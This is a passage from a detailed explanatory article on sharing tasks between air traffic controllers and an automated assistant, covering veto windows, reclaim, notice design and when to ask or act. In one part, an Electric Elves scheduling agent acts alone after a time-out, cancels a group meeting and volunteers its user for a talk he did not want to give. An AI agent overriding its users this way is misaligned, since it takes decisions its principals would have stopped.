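Some of this was due to the computer's limited abilities, and the controllers said they would have delegated more if it could have issued direct routes. The suggestions also ignored the traffic directly around a flight, which mattered most to the controllers. For example, one controller kept a slow cargo aircraft that counted as simple under the altitude rule because it would cross the sector without changing altitude. It was flying just above another control centre's airspace, and the controller was concerned about traffic there.

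Only one controller used each rule, so the experiment can't show which rule works best. The traffic was also fairly light, and there was no wind or radio communication. The controller assigned each flight, so the computer never took one by itself. The results therefore suggest where controllers would draw the boundary, but don't show whether they would accept automatic start.

Before the simulation, the same controllers said that if automation took over separate functions instead of flights, they would want to keep short-term tactical decisions and would be more willing to share or delegate routine work and long-term planning. They saw transferring flights to the next sector as a possible first step, provided they could reject an automatic transfer or make one early. This suggests handovers might be a good candidate for CODA's automatic-start level, although CODA's own example for handovers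 only covers preparation.

### Mixed conflicts

Dividing the traffic can create what researchers call mixed conflicts, in which a flight managed by the controller conflicts with one managed by the computer.

If the computer handles a share *p* of the flights, and the allocation ignores which flights affect each other, the expected share of interacting pairs that are mixed is 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50 per cent when the computer handles half the flights, and still 32 per cent when it handles 80 per cent of them.

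Mixed conflicts are difficult partly because controllers pay less attention to delegated flights. All six controllers in the de Rooij, Tisza and Borst experiment reported this, even though they knew they were still responsible for the computer's aircraft. The only mixed conflict that reached a short-term alert surprised the controller, who hadn't noticed the computer's flight coming out of "a sea of blue aircraft" (delegated flights were shown in blue). The other controllers avoided potential mixed conflicts in time, but even one surprise in six light-traffic sessions is concerning, especially because delegation would be most useful in busy periods.

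In their 2022 task analysis, de Rooij and colleagues describe several ways to resolve a mixed conflict:

- The controller can resolve it manually, or give the other flight to the computer so that the computer handles both.
- The computer can propose a solution. If the solution would move one of the controller's aircraft, the authors recommend that the computer wait for approval.
- The computer can steer its own aircraft around the controller's.

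The last option requires the least work from the controller, but moving only one aircraft can be inefficient. The controller and the computer could also keep reacting to each other's moves. If the controller has to resolve the conflict, they must first catch up on a flight they have largely stopped following.

It would be better to prevent mixed conflicts by giving flights that affect each other to the same side, either the controller or the computer. In *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025), de Rooij compared this interaction-based division with a simpler one based on traffic streams. Fourteen controllers took part, and this time they couldn't change the allocation, which gave about half the flights to each side. They preferred the interaction-based division, which was also slightly more efficient. De Rooij concludes that the computer should be able to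 give the same instructions as a controller and have the same information about agreements with neighbouring sectors.

This method works best when the traffic falls into separate groups. If flight A affects B, B affects C and C affects D, all four belong on the same side. In a crowded sector, such chains could include most of the traffic. The designer would then have to choose between a very uneven division and some mixed conflicts.

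CODA's task-based boundary largely avoids mixed conflicts, because the controller remains responsible for separating every aircraft. However, it splits authority over a single flight. The assistant may be responsible for a flight's code change while the controller plans its descent, so the two have to coordinate. CODA's flight-based simulation was closer to the Delft arrangement than the 2026 specification is.

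### Can software tell which flights are simple?

Dividing work by flight also requires a reliable way to identify simple flights. De Rooij tested this by adding one flight at a time to real radar pictures. Fifteen controllers rated how complex the added flight was and marked the other aircraft that influenced their rating. They agreed fairly well about the simplest and most complex flights.

Software predicted well which other aircraft mattered, at least when the controllers fully agreed. In those cases, it found 79 of the 89 aircraft they had all marked and wrongly added eight. The most useful information was how close the two aircraft would come and whether their altitude ranges overlapped.

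The model was much worse at predicting the complexity rating itself, explaining only about 16 per cent of the variation in ratings from controllers who were not in its training data. That is too weak for allocating flights automatically, except perhaps for the simplest and most complex flights. De Rooij suggests leaving uncertain flights with the controller, because handling a simple flight by hand is a smaller nuisance than giving the computer a complex one too soon.

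However, the flights that are safest to delegate may also be the least useful. A proposal from the 1990s put flights that needed no action in a separate group, but according to de Rooij and colleagues, this saved little work because controllers already paid little attention to those flights. CODA's routine tasks are more useful to delegate because a code change takes up the controller's time even when the flight otherwise needs little attention.

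### Limiting the size of the action

*Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center in which the computer detected conflicts and resolved many of them by itself, whereas CODA never lets its assistant do either of these.

In the NASA simulation, the computer could send a solution directly to the aircraft if it stayed within these limits:

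| Measure | Approximate limit |
|---|---|
| Delay to the aircraft | 90 seconds |
| Change of heading | 60 degrees |
| Change of altitude | 2,200 feet |
| Change of speed | 200 knots |

If the solution went beyond the limits, the computer passed the conflict to the controller and marked it in yellow. The display could show a conflict ten minutes before the predicted loss of separation, but the computer couldn't send its solution until eight minutes before. If the computer found the conflict early, the controller had about two minutes to look at it and step in.

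A separate function handled conflicts that were still unresolved three minutes before the loss of separation. It could show the controller a suggested turn at that point and send the turn instruction automatically once two minutes remained. The computer was therefore allowed to act alone in some of the most urgent situations.

The simulation took place in August 2012 and covered five high-altitude sectors around Cleveland. Five managers from the US Federal Aviation Administration, all with current radar qualifications, worked as the controllers. After a day of training, they completed six 40-minute runs with about twice the normal traffic. A sector usually held about 13 to 17 aircraft at the time, but in the simulation the number peaked at well over 30.

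Cabrall and colleagues report that the arrangement remained workable at these traffic levels and that the controllers met their safety and capacity goals. Some controllers were fairly passive while others intervened actively, and they differed in how much they trusted the computer. The results are encouraging, but they come from five people in a simulation where every aircraft had the necessary data link. All six runs also used the same division of work, so they can't be used to judge whether the limits were in the right place.

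The main advantage of such limits is that the computer can check them. It can calculate how far its proposed turn would take the aircraft without predicting whether the controller would call the turn routine. CODA's condition that a task have limited consequences could be made testable in the same way, by setting a maximum delay or route change for each kind of task.

But the size of an action is a poor guide to its importance. A climb of 1,000 feet is well within NASA's limit, but it could put an aircraft at an altitude that the controller was saving for another flight. Some limits may also have little effect. Few solutions would reach the 200-knot limit, because cruising aircraft usually fly close to their best speed and have little room to change it.

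### Telling the computer to leave a flight alone

None of these boundaries gives the computer access to the controller's unspoken plan. NASA's researchers partly addressed this problem with a short command that let the controller stop the computer, in advance, from sending conflict solutions to a particular aircraft on its own. The block lasted until the controller lifted it or handed the flight to the next sector. The researchers added the command because participants in earlier studies wanted more control.

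CODA similarly lets the controller keep a particular flight at the manual level. This suits a flight that will need special treatment for several minutes, because the controller chooses once instead of vetoing each new task. It works less well when the reason is short-lived, such as an unfinished conversation with another sector. The controller would have to anticipate that the assistant might step in, set the exclusion during a busy moment and remember to remove it later.

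The system could set some exclusions automatically. For example, if the controller has an open coordination request for a flight, the assistant could wait for the other sector to reply before starting that flight's handover. The controller would then need to set exclusions only for plans that aren't recorded in the system. Designers could use records of excluded flights and vetoed tasks to find situations that the eligibility rules still miss.

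## What can the operator still undo, and for how long?

At the automatic-start level, the assistant sometimes announces an eligible task that the controller wanted to keep or delay. The controller can still intervene, but the effect depends on how far the task has progressed.

### Six states of one task

Veyrié and colleagues' description of an automatic start implies roughly six states, though they don't number the steps. For a transponder-code change, the states would look like this.

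| State | What is happening | What the controller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | The rules allow the assistant to take the code change, but it has announced nothing | Do the task, or keep the flight at the manual level |
| Announced | The notice is on the screen and the countdown is running | Veto, which keeps the task with the controller |
| Owned by the assistant | The countdown has ended and the card is in the assistant's column | Reclaim the task, which cancels the change |
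| Waiting | The assistant has prepared the change and is waiting for the right moment | Reclaim the task, which cancels the change |
| Executing | The instruction is going out | Take the task back and correct its effects |
| Done | The flight has its new code | Correct the code by normal procedure |

A veto and a reclaim before execution have nearly the same result. Either way, the card returns to the controller's side, the assistant cancels whatever it was preparing, and the system logs the event. An intermediate version of CODA's screens treated them the same. The assistant took flights and tasks immediately, and the controller cancelled by reassigning them with a button.

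Distinguishing veto from reclaim is still useful because objections arise at different times. A veto suits an objection the controller already has when the notice appears, such as a pilot's missing readback. Reclaim also covers later events. If the next sector calls about the flight half a minute after the countdown ends, the controller can still take back the code change.

The operator can reclaim a task only if the assistant waits between taking it and carrying it out. If the assistant sends the instruction as soon as the countdown ends, the veto window and the reclaim period end together. Veyrié and colleagues set no minimum wait, so a system could offer reclaim but leave the operator no time to use it.

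After either action, the flight still needs its new code, and the controller has to remember it. The task may also still be eligible, and the specification has no rule for how soon the assistant may announce it again. A controller who vetoes a task for a reason that lasts two minutes might have to veto it several times. The assistant could avoid this by leaving a vetoed task alone until the controller assigns it, and sending a reminder only if time is running out.

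### After the commit point

The idea of letting operators reclaim a task until execution starts came from the controllers in the October 2024 workshop. One comment was "if CODA hasn't started ...you can still get it back". Veyrié and colleagues made this a requirement, with the start of execution as the commit point.

After the commit point, reclaiming a task no longer undoes anything. The controller takes back responsibility for the task and corrects or completes it through normal air traffic control procedures. For a code change, this could mean giving the pilot another code, waiting for the readback and checking that the radar display shows the right flight.

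The same action on the same card can therefore either cancel an instruction or leave the controller to deal with its consequences. This is risky near the commit point. If the controller presses the button just as the instruction goes out, and the card moves back as usual, the controller may believe that the assistant cancelled the change while the pilot is already selecting the new code. The interface needs to show which of the two happened, for example with "cancelled" or "already sent, now yours". A countdown to the commit point would make such late presses less common, but it couldn't rule them out.

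"The start of execution" is also hard to pin down when a task has several steps. To prepare a handover, an assistant might collect the flight's data, fill in a message, send it to the next sector and wait for a reply. If execution starts when the assistant collects the data, the controller can no longer cancel from that point, even though nothing has happened yet that would need correcting. It would be better to put the commit point at the first step that someone outside the control position can see or act on, which here is sending the message.

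### What a reclaim can't reverse

Moving a card between columns is completely reversible, but the effects of a task may not be. If the assistant has only shown a reminder, there is nothing to correct. If it has changed an entry in the flight's record, the controller can change it back unless someone has already used it. A message to the next sector is harder to take back, because the controller there may already have made room for the flight.

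An instruction to a pilot is even harder to undo. The controller can replace it with a second instruction, but that takes more radio time, and for a while the two may be working with different information. The correction may also arrive after the pilot has acted.

CODA's condition that a task be reversible is therefore hard to meet once an instruction has reached the pilot. The present design mostly avoids this problem, because the assistant can't send pilots its own instructions.

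A later system might keep the same columns and buttons but send routine instructions by data link. Tasks would look just as reversible on the screen, but a late reclaim would undo much less. For each task, its designers would have to reassess what the controller would need to do, and how quickly, if the assistant had already carried it out.

### What the notice has to explain

A controller can use the veto only if the notice makes clear what the assistant is about to do. Veyrié and colleagues built CODA's explanations around five questions. For the code change, the answers might read as follows:

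- What changed? The assistant is about to take over a task.
- Which flight or task does it affect? The code change for this flight, due before it leaves the sector.
- Why now? The system predicts heavy traffic and many routine tasks.
- What happens if I do nothing? The task moves to the assistant in 15 seconds.
- What can I do? Veto the transfer, look at the details or return to the manual level.

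A controller who mistakes the notice of an automatic start for a proposal may ignore it and lose a task they meant to keep. CODA's design guards against this with a countdown and "decision barriers", which are horizontal lines on the timeline that mark when a task is due for review or execution.

The short answers appear automatically, while further details appear only on request, because controllers wanted more information but didn't want to lose time checking the assistant's work. They said that "you cannot see what CODA is doing" and that they needed to know what each task code meant. For the same reason, the notice explains one transfer and leaves out the calculation behind the active level. Veyrié and colleagues haven't tested whether controllers understand the notices better as a result.

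The controllers also suggested putting a CODA symbol next to any value the assistant had changed. The symbol would be most useful after the commit point, when controllers have to find a change before they can correct it.

The position of the notice also matters. The prototype used a separate assistant display, which its designers describe as a compromise for the research project. They would prefer to show the main cues beside the aircraft on the radar display, on the flight strip or on the task timeline. The controller would not have to look as far, but the designers would have to keep the assistant's messages distinct from certified information and safety alerts.

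### Five, ten or fifteen seconds?

The prototype gave the controller five seconds to veto. The two expert controllers at the October 2024 workshop rejected this as "much too short". One comment was that 10 seconds would be better and 15 "even better". In response, Veyrié and colleagues required a longer window or one that the operating organisation could configure.

This is fairly good evidence that five seconds is too short, since a controller handling heavy traffic is unlikely to need less time than one reviewing a prototype. It is weak evidence for any particular replacement, because nobody measured the two controllers' response times and 15 seconds was just the longest value they mentioned.

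A simple model helps to show what a longer window can achieve. Suppose the assistant announces a task that the controller would want to stop. The chance of a timely veto is:

P(W) = (1 − u) × F(W)

W is the length of the window in seconds, and u is the chance that the controller never sees the notice. F(W) is the share of seen notices that the controller responds to within W seconds. The response time includes seeing the notice, reading it, judging the situation and pressing the button.

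Suppose, for illustration, that the controller misses one notice in ten and responds to the rest in a median of 6 seconds. Suppose also that response times follow a lognormal distribution, in which most responses are fairly quick but a few take much longer. With a spread parameter (sigma) of 0.6, about two thirds of responses take between 3.3 and 10.9 seconds. Allowing for missed notices, the chance of a timely veto is about 34 per cent with a 5-second window, 72 per cent with 10 seconds and 84 per cent with 15.

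The first five extra seconds add 38 percentage points, and the next five add only 12. Extending the window beyond 15 seconds can add at most six more, because the chance can't exceed 90 per cent if the controller never sees one notice in ten. These figures match the controllers' preferences but don't confirm them, because the inputs are assumptions. Whether the 84 per cent chance at 15 seconds is enough depends on how much harm an unwanted start would do.

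### How often do controllers miss a notice?

Experiments with conflict alerts and other warnings give some idea of realistic values for u. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* (Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2014) tested five notice designs in a simplified radar simulation. Thirty air traffic control specialists, five of them controllers, guided an aircraft along a route while notices appeared elsewhere on a large screen. Each participant received eight notices of each design and had about 20 seconds after each notice to click on the aircraft concerned.

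Two of the designs were already in service in France. Participants missed 20 of 240 notices in static coloured text and 21 of 240 in blinking text. They missed none in the three designs that used more movement, such as yellow chevrons pulsing around the aircraft's label.

These miss rates are close to the assumed value of 10 per cent, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had told participants to give notices priority over their main task, and participants responded to 95 per cent of notices within 6.4 seconds. Clicking to acknowledge a notice also takes less thought than deciding whether to veto a task.

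In *Red Alert*, Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020) tested 22 experienced controllers under harder conditions. The controllers managed arriving aircraft in two 15-minute scenarios, each with six conflict alerts. In one scenario, which used the standard blinking alert, they detected only 57.9 per cent of the alerts and took an average of 9.7 seconds to respond. In the other, an orange-red flash covered the whole screen for 0.3 seconds with each alert. Detection rose to 69.4 per cent, and the average response time fell to 6.4 seconds.

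The researchers hadn't explained the flash beforehand. The half of the controllers who understood its purpose detected 91.7 per cent of the alerts that came with it, in an average of 3.6 seconds. The others took it for a fault or a deliberate distraction and detected 47 per cent. The researchers didn't assign controllers to these groups, so the difference may partly reflect who was already more attentive. Even so, it suggests that controllers need to learn what a notice looks like before they have to react to one in heavy traffic.

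The following table applies the veto model to these results, using the same assumed spread of 0.6 and a median response time calculated from the reported average.

| Source of the values | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 15 seconds | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | 34% | 72% | 84% | 90% |
| Saint-Lot and colleagues, standard alert | 12% | 37% | 49% | 58% |
| Saint-Lot and colleagues, with flash | 32% | 59% | 66% | 69% |
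| With flash, controllers who understood it | 74% | 90% | 91% | 92% |

With the standard alert, a 15-second window would allow a timely veto in only about half of cases. The controllers who understood the flash would do better with a 5-second window than the whole group would with the standard alert and unlimited time. A designer who only lengthens the countdown may therefore miss the larger improvement from making the notice easier to see and recognise.

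The table is a rough guide, because conflict alerts are urgent and always need attention, while most automatic-start notices would concern tasks that the controller is happy to give up and would usually need no response. Imbert and colleagues point out that people pay less attention to alerts that are frequent and often false. Controllers might likewise stop reading notices that almost never require action, and so miss the few automatic starts they would want to veto.

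A stronger signal can get a faster response, but it can also interfere with the operator's main task. In the experiment by Imbert and colleagues, participants responded fastest to two designs that affected much of the screen. One drew circles converging on the aircraft, and the other darkened everything else. Both also made participants less accurate at their main task. The pulsing chevrons did not reduce accuracy, and Imbert and colleagues considered them the best compromise.

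Even the chevrons may be too strong for a code change. Imbert and colleagues recommend matching the strength of an alert to the seriousness of the situation, and a routine notice that looks like a conflict alert could distract from a real one. A notice could instead start quietly beside the aircraft and become more noticeable towards the end of the countdown, though nobody has tested this with CODA.

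### A second chance through reclaim

The model treats a missed notice as a lost opportunity, but with CODA the card stays visible in the assistant's column, so the controller may still see it later and reclaim the task before execution starts.

If v is the chance of a timely veto and r is the chance of a timely reclaim after the veto window has passed, the total chance of stopping the task is:

v + (1 − v) × r

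With a 10-second window, v is 72 per cent under the original assumptions. If the controller then has an even chance of finding and reclaiming the task in time (r = 0.5), the combined chance of a veto or reclaim is 86 per cent, slightly more than a 15-second veto window achieves by itself. This value of r is invented, and r would probably fall when the controller is busy, which is also when automatic start is most likely to be active. Still, a wait before execution can help as much as a longer countdown, without keeping the notice on the screen.

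### When the task can't wait

The veto window can't be longer than the time left before the assistant must start the task. If a code change has to start within 40 seconds, a 15-second veto window leaves up to 25 seconds for reclaim. If it has to start within 8 seconds, giving the controller all 8 seconds to object leaves no time for reclaim, and the chance of a timely veto would be about 62 per cent under the original assumptions.

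CODA could avoid most such cases by announcing tasks earlier, since it forecasts several minutes ahead. But if the notice comes very early, the controller may not yet know whether the transfer will be inconvenient, because the pilot hasn't called or the neighbouring sector hasn't replied. An early notice therefore works best with a long reclaim period, so that the controller can still take the task back once the situation is clearer.

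If the assistant discovers a task when less time remains than the minimum veto window, a simple rule could forbid it from starting the task automatically. It could instead propose taking the task, which would stay with the controller unless the controller confirmed the transfer.

One fixed window for every task is easy to remember but ignores differences between tasks. An FAA (2017) catalogue sorts controller alerts by features such as urgency, the time available to respond and the consequences of not responding. CODA could use the same features to set a minimum window for each type of task. Changing the window from moment to moment would be riskier, since controllers would have to read each countdown to know how long they had.

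### Several notices at once

Automatic start is most useful when many tasks are due at the same time, so notices may also arrive together. Former controllers warned Marsman and colleagues that the assistant shouldn't flood the controller with notifications when it starts actions, because the controller has to keep a mental picture of the traffic.

In the veto model, a queue of notices quickly uses up the available time. If three notices appear at once and the controller handles them one at a time, the first response takes the time assumed earlier and each further notice adds 4 seconds. The chances of a timely veto are then as follows.

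| Notice | 5-second window | 10-second window | 15-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34% | 72% | 84% |
| Second | Under 1% | 45% | 76% |
| Third | 0% | 3% | 54% |

A 10-second window that seems adequate for one notice is almost useless for the third. The assistant could announce tasks one at a time, but with 15-second windows it could take only four tasks a minute. It could also order the notices by priority, as Marsman and colleagues recommend, so that the controller sees the most important one first. Or it could start each countdown only after the controller has dealt with the previous notice. This would protect the controller's time to respond, but the assistant could no longer count on proceeding when the controller doesn't respond.

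CODA can also group tasks that share a flight or a task type and apply one decision to all of them. If all three notices concern the same flight, the controller can take back all the tasks with one action. Grouping by type would help when the radio frequency is congested and the controller wants to delay all code changes.

Grouped reclaim has two drawbacks. The controller may get back several tasks that the assistant could have handled easily, when workload is already high. The group may also contain tasks on both sides of the commit point, so one press would cancel some actions and leave the controller responsible for correcting others. The interface would have to list each result separately, because a message such as "three tasks reclaimed" would not show that one of them still needed a call to the pilot.

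### Three seconds' warning in a car

Rules for cars already set a minimum notice for some actions that a computer starts by itself. UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which help with driving while the driver remains responsible. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, the original regulation has been in force since 22 September 2024, and an adopted set of amendments, the 01 series, introduced provisions for manoeuvres that the system initiates.

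A post on Futurium, a discussion platform of the European Commission, summarises the 01 series rules for lane changes. The car may start a lane change without the driver's confirmation, but it must give at least three seconds' notice before it begins to move sideways. The notice must be continuous and visual, with a sound or a haptic signal such as a vibration. The driver must be able to reject or override the manoeuvre.

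This resembles CODA's automatic-start level, with a much shorter window. Under the original assumptions about controllers, a controller given a 3-second window could veto in time only about 11 per cent of the time. Three seconds may still be enough for a driver, who is watching one road, has the controls within reach and gets a signal that doesn't depend on sight alone. A controller may be looking at the other side of a large screen while listening to a pilot, and an extra sound could interfere with the radio call.

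The commit point also differs. A driver has three seconds to intervene before a lane change starts and can still override it afterwards, although this becomes more dangerous once the car is partly in the other lane. A controller has no such control over an instruction once it has reached the pilot, which is a reason to allow more time before it is sent.

The car also checks whether someone is available to object, using a system that monitors the driver's hands and eyes, according to the Futurium post. Governments are still working on what should happen when attention lapses. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the UK proposed that manufacturers describe how their system behaves if it detects a disengaged driver during a manoeuvre. It also reports that, during work on a further set of amendments, Norway welcomed better driver monitoring but objected that more hands-off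 driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring these systems too close to automated driving.

CODA could adopt a similar check, using eye tracking to find out whether the controller had looked at a notice and holding the countdown if not. Li and Li (2024), in *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*, distinguish controllers who never see a warning from those who look at it without registering it and those who misinterpret it. Eye tracking would readily detect that a controller hadn't looked, but a controller who looked at the notice and mistook it for a proposal would still lose the task when the countdown ended.

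## When should a system ask first, and when should it act?

A request for confirmation fails if the controller doesn't answer it, and a veto fails if the controller misses the notice or responds too late. Designers can use decision theory to compare these failures by how likely each one is and how much harm it does.

### Two thresholds

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described LookOut, an assistant for the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking, depending on which option had the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

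With only two options, acting and doing nothing, the calculation is short. Let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants the action and C the harm of acting when the user doesn't, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the assistant should act when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit is 10 and the harm 30, the assistant should act only when p is above 0.75.

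Asking does little harm if the user doesn't want the action, but it is worth slightly less than acting if the user does. Suppose asking is worth 8 if the user wants the action and −2 if not. Asking then beats doing nothing once p passes 0.2, and acting beats asking only once p passes about 0.93. The option to ask therefore raises the threshold for acting from 0.75 to about 0.93.

The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. Unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and in this example doubling the harm to 60 raises the upper threshold to about 0.97. Inaction does more harm when the user is rushed, which lowers the threshold for acting in the two-option case. If the assistant can also ask, being rushed favours acting over asking only if waiting for the reply wastes valuable time. A controller in heavy traffic is usually both concentrating and rushed,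 so the two effects oppose each other.

CODA's switching rule raises the level of proactiveness when the controller is busy, but it doesn't estimate whether the controller wants the assistant to take a particular task or how much harm a mistake would do. The eligibility rules have to account for both. They only classify tasks as eligible or not, so a barely eligible task and a completely harmless one are treated the same.

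LookOut had two other features that would suit a controller's assistant. If it couldn't find a definite date in a message, it showed the most relevant day, week or month instead of guessing an appointment. CODA's assistant is similarly cautious when it only prepares a handover. LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds directly, without having to quantify their annoyance.

If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited for a while and then withdrew it. This works when nobody else depends on the answer.

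### When nobody answers

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California, where each researcher had a software agent that rescheduled meetings if its user was going to be late. The first version learned from examples when to ask its user, but then waited indefinitely for an answer, even while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time-out, and the agent made the decision itself if it got no answer within five minutes. One agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting this way, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give.

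Scerri and colleagues replaced these fixed rules with transfer-of-control strategies, planned sequences that set out who decides and for how long. In their notation, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide, then the agent decides. A strategy can also include steps that allow more time for the decision, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes and asking again.

CODA's proposal level corresponds to H with no time limit. Its automatic-start level, with a 15-second veto window, is close to H(15)A. The cancelled research meeting shows how automatic start can go wrong, since the agent made a bad decision and nobody objected in time.

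To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate their expected utilities. If the agent asks and takes over at time T, the expected utility is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) × [Q_H − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

Here f(t) describes how likely the human is to answer at each moment, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the accumulated penalty for waiting. The first part covers answers that arrive in time, and the second covers cases where the agent has to decide.

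The agent should take the decision back once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of a human decision. Suppose the human's decision is worth 20 points more than the agent's, and the user takes five minutes to answer on average, with the same chance of answering in every minute. A minute of waiting is worth about 20 ÷ 5 = 4 points. If waiting loses a steady 2 points a minute, the agent should keep waiting, however long it has waited. If the loss per minute keeps rising, the agent should take over when it passes 4. With an average response time of an hour, a minute of waiting is worth a third of a point, so at a loss of 2 points a minute the agent shouldn't wait at all. Scerri and colleagues estimated response times of five minutes for users at their desks and an hour for users on a handheld device.

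A time limit therefore makes most sense when delay does more harm as time passes. Delaying a code change does almost no harm until the flight approaches the edge of the sector, and then the harm grows quickly. A limit tied to that deadline would fit the task better than a fixed number of seconds after the request.

The following table gives some of the expected utilities that Scerri and colleagues calculated from rough values for their own office.

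| Situation | Decide at once | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking helps greatly in the first case but not at all in the last. Asking and waiting indefinitely scored no higher than −277 in any of the six situations examined.

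They also varied the penalty for keeping other people waiting and found that the agent would ask most often when the penalty was intermediate. When the penalty was low, the agent's own decision was good enough, and when it was very high, the risk of getting no answer was too great. CODA's proposal level may likewise suit moderately urgent tasks better than trivial or very urgent ones.

In the second half of 2000, about ten people used the improved agents for nearly 700 meetings, and the serious mistakes of the first version didn't recur. Users could also forbid the agent to act alone in situations they chose, such as the last five minutes before a meeting. For another task, choosing who would give a talk, conditions varied so little that a fixed ask-then-decide rule in three lines of code did about as well as the full calculation. This is encouraging for an air traffic system, because a safety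 analyst can check a fixed rule for each type of task much more easily than an optimiser.

### Comparing a request with a veto

A simple formula can combine Horvitz's costs with the chance that a request goes unanswered. For one task, it compares the average cost of starting while allowing a veto with the average cost of asking first. The values in the table are invented, and r now stands for the chance of no answer, not the chance of a reclaim.

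| Symbol | Meaning | Normal | Busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the operator wants the action | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| n | Cost of reading a notice | 1 | 1 |
| a | Cost of answering a request | 2 | 2 |
| v | Chance of a timely veto of an unwanted action | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| k | Cost of a veto | 3 | 3 |
| r | Chance that a request gets no answer | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| D | Cost of the resulting delay | 10 | 10 |
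| E | Cost of an unwanted action that nobody stops | Unknown | Unknown |

Starting with a veto is better when:

n + (1 − p)[v·k + (1 − v)·E] < a + p·r·D

On the left, the operator reads the notice and, if the action is unwanted, either vetoes it or suffers the error. On the right, the operator deals with the request and, if a wanted action gets no answer, also suffers the delay. The response-time model for the veto window could provide the value of v.

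With the normal values, starting has a loss of 1.105 + 0.015E and asking has a loss of 3.9, so starting is better until E reaches about 186. When the operator is busy, this limit falls to about 163. The drop is small because changing r and changing v have large, opposite effects that mostly cancel.

| Situation | r | v | Starting wins until E reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.2 | 0.7 | 186 |
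| More requests go unanswered | 0.5 | 0.7 | 376 |
| Fewer vetoes arrive in time | 0.2 | 0.3 | 82 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.3 | 163 |

Overloaded people leave requests unanswered, which favours starting tasks automatically, but they also fail to veto tasks, which counts against it. With these values, being busy lowers the limit when D is below about 36 and raises it when D is higher. High workload is therefore a good reason to start a task automatically only if a delay would do serious harm or a mistake would do little.

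The probability p that the operator wants the action has an even larger effect. With the other normal values unchanged, the limit is about 36 when p is 0.8 and 986 when p is 0.99. Even with no veto, a p of 0.99 gives a limit of 298, higher than the original 186. Choosing tasks that controllers almost always want to hand over may therefore help more than improving the veto.

For small tasks, it may be best for the system to do nothing. Asking takes 3.9 units of effort on average in the normal case, so it takes less effort to leave the operator with any task that needs less than about 4 units. A code change might well be that small, especially if the controller is already talking to the pilot.

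### When there is no time to ask

Sometimes the operator has no time to answer a request or respond to a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that a machine may then need the authority to act by itself. In their main example, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver doesn't react. The computer can either warn the driver or apply the brakes. In both cases it must first detect the danger and recognise that the driver isn't braking, but a warning works only if the driver also responds in time:

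- Chance that a warning prevents the accident = P(computer detects danger) × P(computer recognises inaction) × P(driver responds)
- Chance that braking prevents the accident = P(computer detects danger) × P(computer recognises inaction)

With invented values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.8, the warning prevents 75 per cent of accidents and automatic braking prevents 94 per cent. Braking can never do worse on this measure, because the warning adds a step that can fail.

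False alarms are equally likely with both designs, but an unnecessary warning is only annoying, while unnecessary braking could cause a rear-end collision. The formulas also don't include how often real emergencies occur. Suppose that one check in 1,000 involves a real emergency with an inattentive driver, and that the computer wrongly detects danger in one of every 1,000 safe situations. The car would then brake unnecessarily about as often as it braked for good reason. By this argument, automatic braking prevents more accidents, but the case for using it also depends on a very low false-alarm rate.

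A car's computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information. This leaves the driver less time to respond to a warning, but automatic brakes need much less time than a driver does. The later the computer decides, therefore, the stronger the case for braking automatically instead of warning the driver.

Inagaki and Sheridan also describe driving-simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking. Drivers were less willing to accept a system that blocked the steering when they began an unsafe lane change, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more easily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. They recommend letting the driver override the block by steering harder.

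With CODA, the assistant's data may look exactly the same whether the controller has forgotten a code change or is delaying it on purpose. If the assistant acts, it could therefore be making a change the controller forgot or going against the controller's decision.

### Pulling up for an unconscious pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is an extreme case of late action. It flies F-16s and some other fighter aircraft away from the ground when the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious. A hard turn can make a pilot black out, and an unconscious pilot can't confirm a request. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground.

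The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Edwards AFB, the US Air Force base where test pilots flew the system, the recovery starts as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity, until it is clear of the ground. The pilot can override the system at any time.

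Waiting until the last moment makes it much more likely that the pilot wants the action. Fighter pilots often fly low or dive on purpose, and an earlier recovery would interfere with these maneuvers. By the time Auto GCAS acts, a pilot who was aware of the danger would normally have pulled up already. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. In the formula, p and r are both close to 1 and D is the loss of the aircraft and pilot, so asking first makes no sense.

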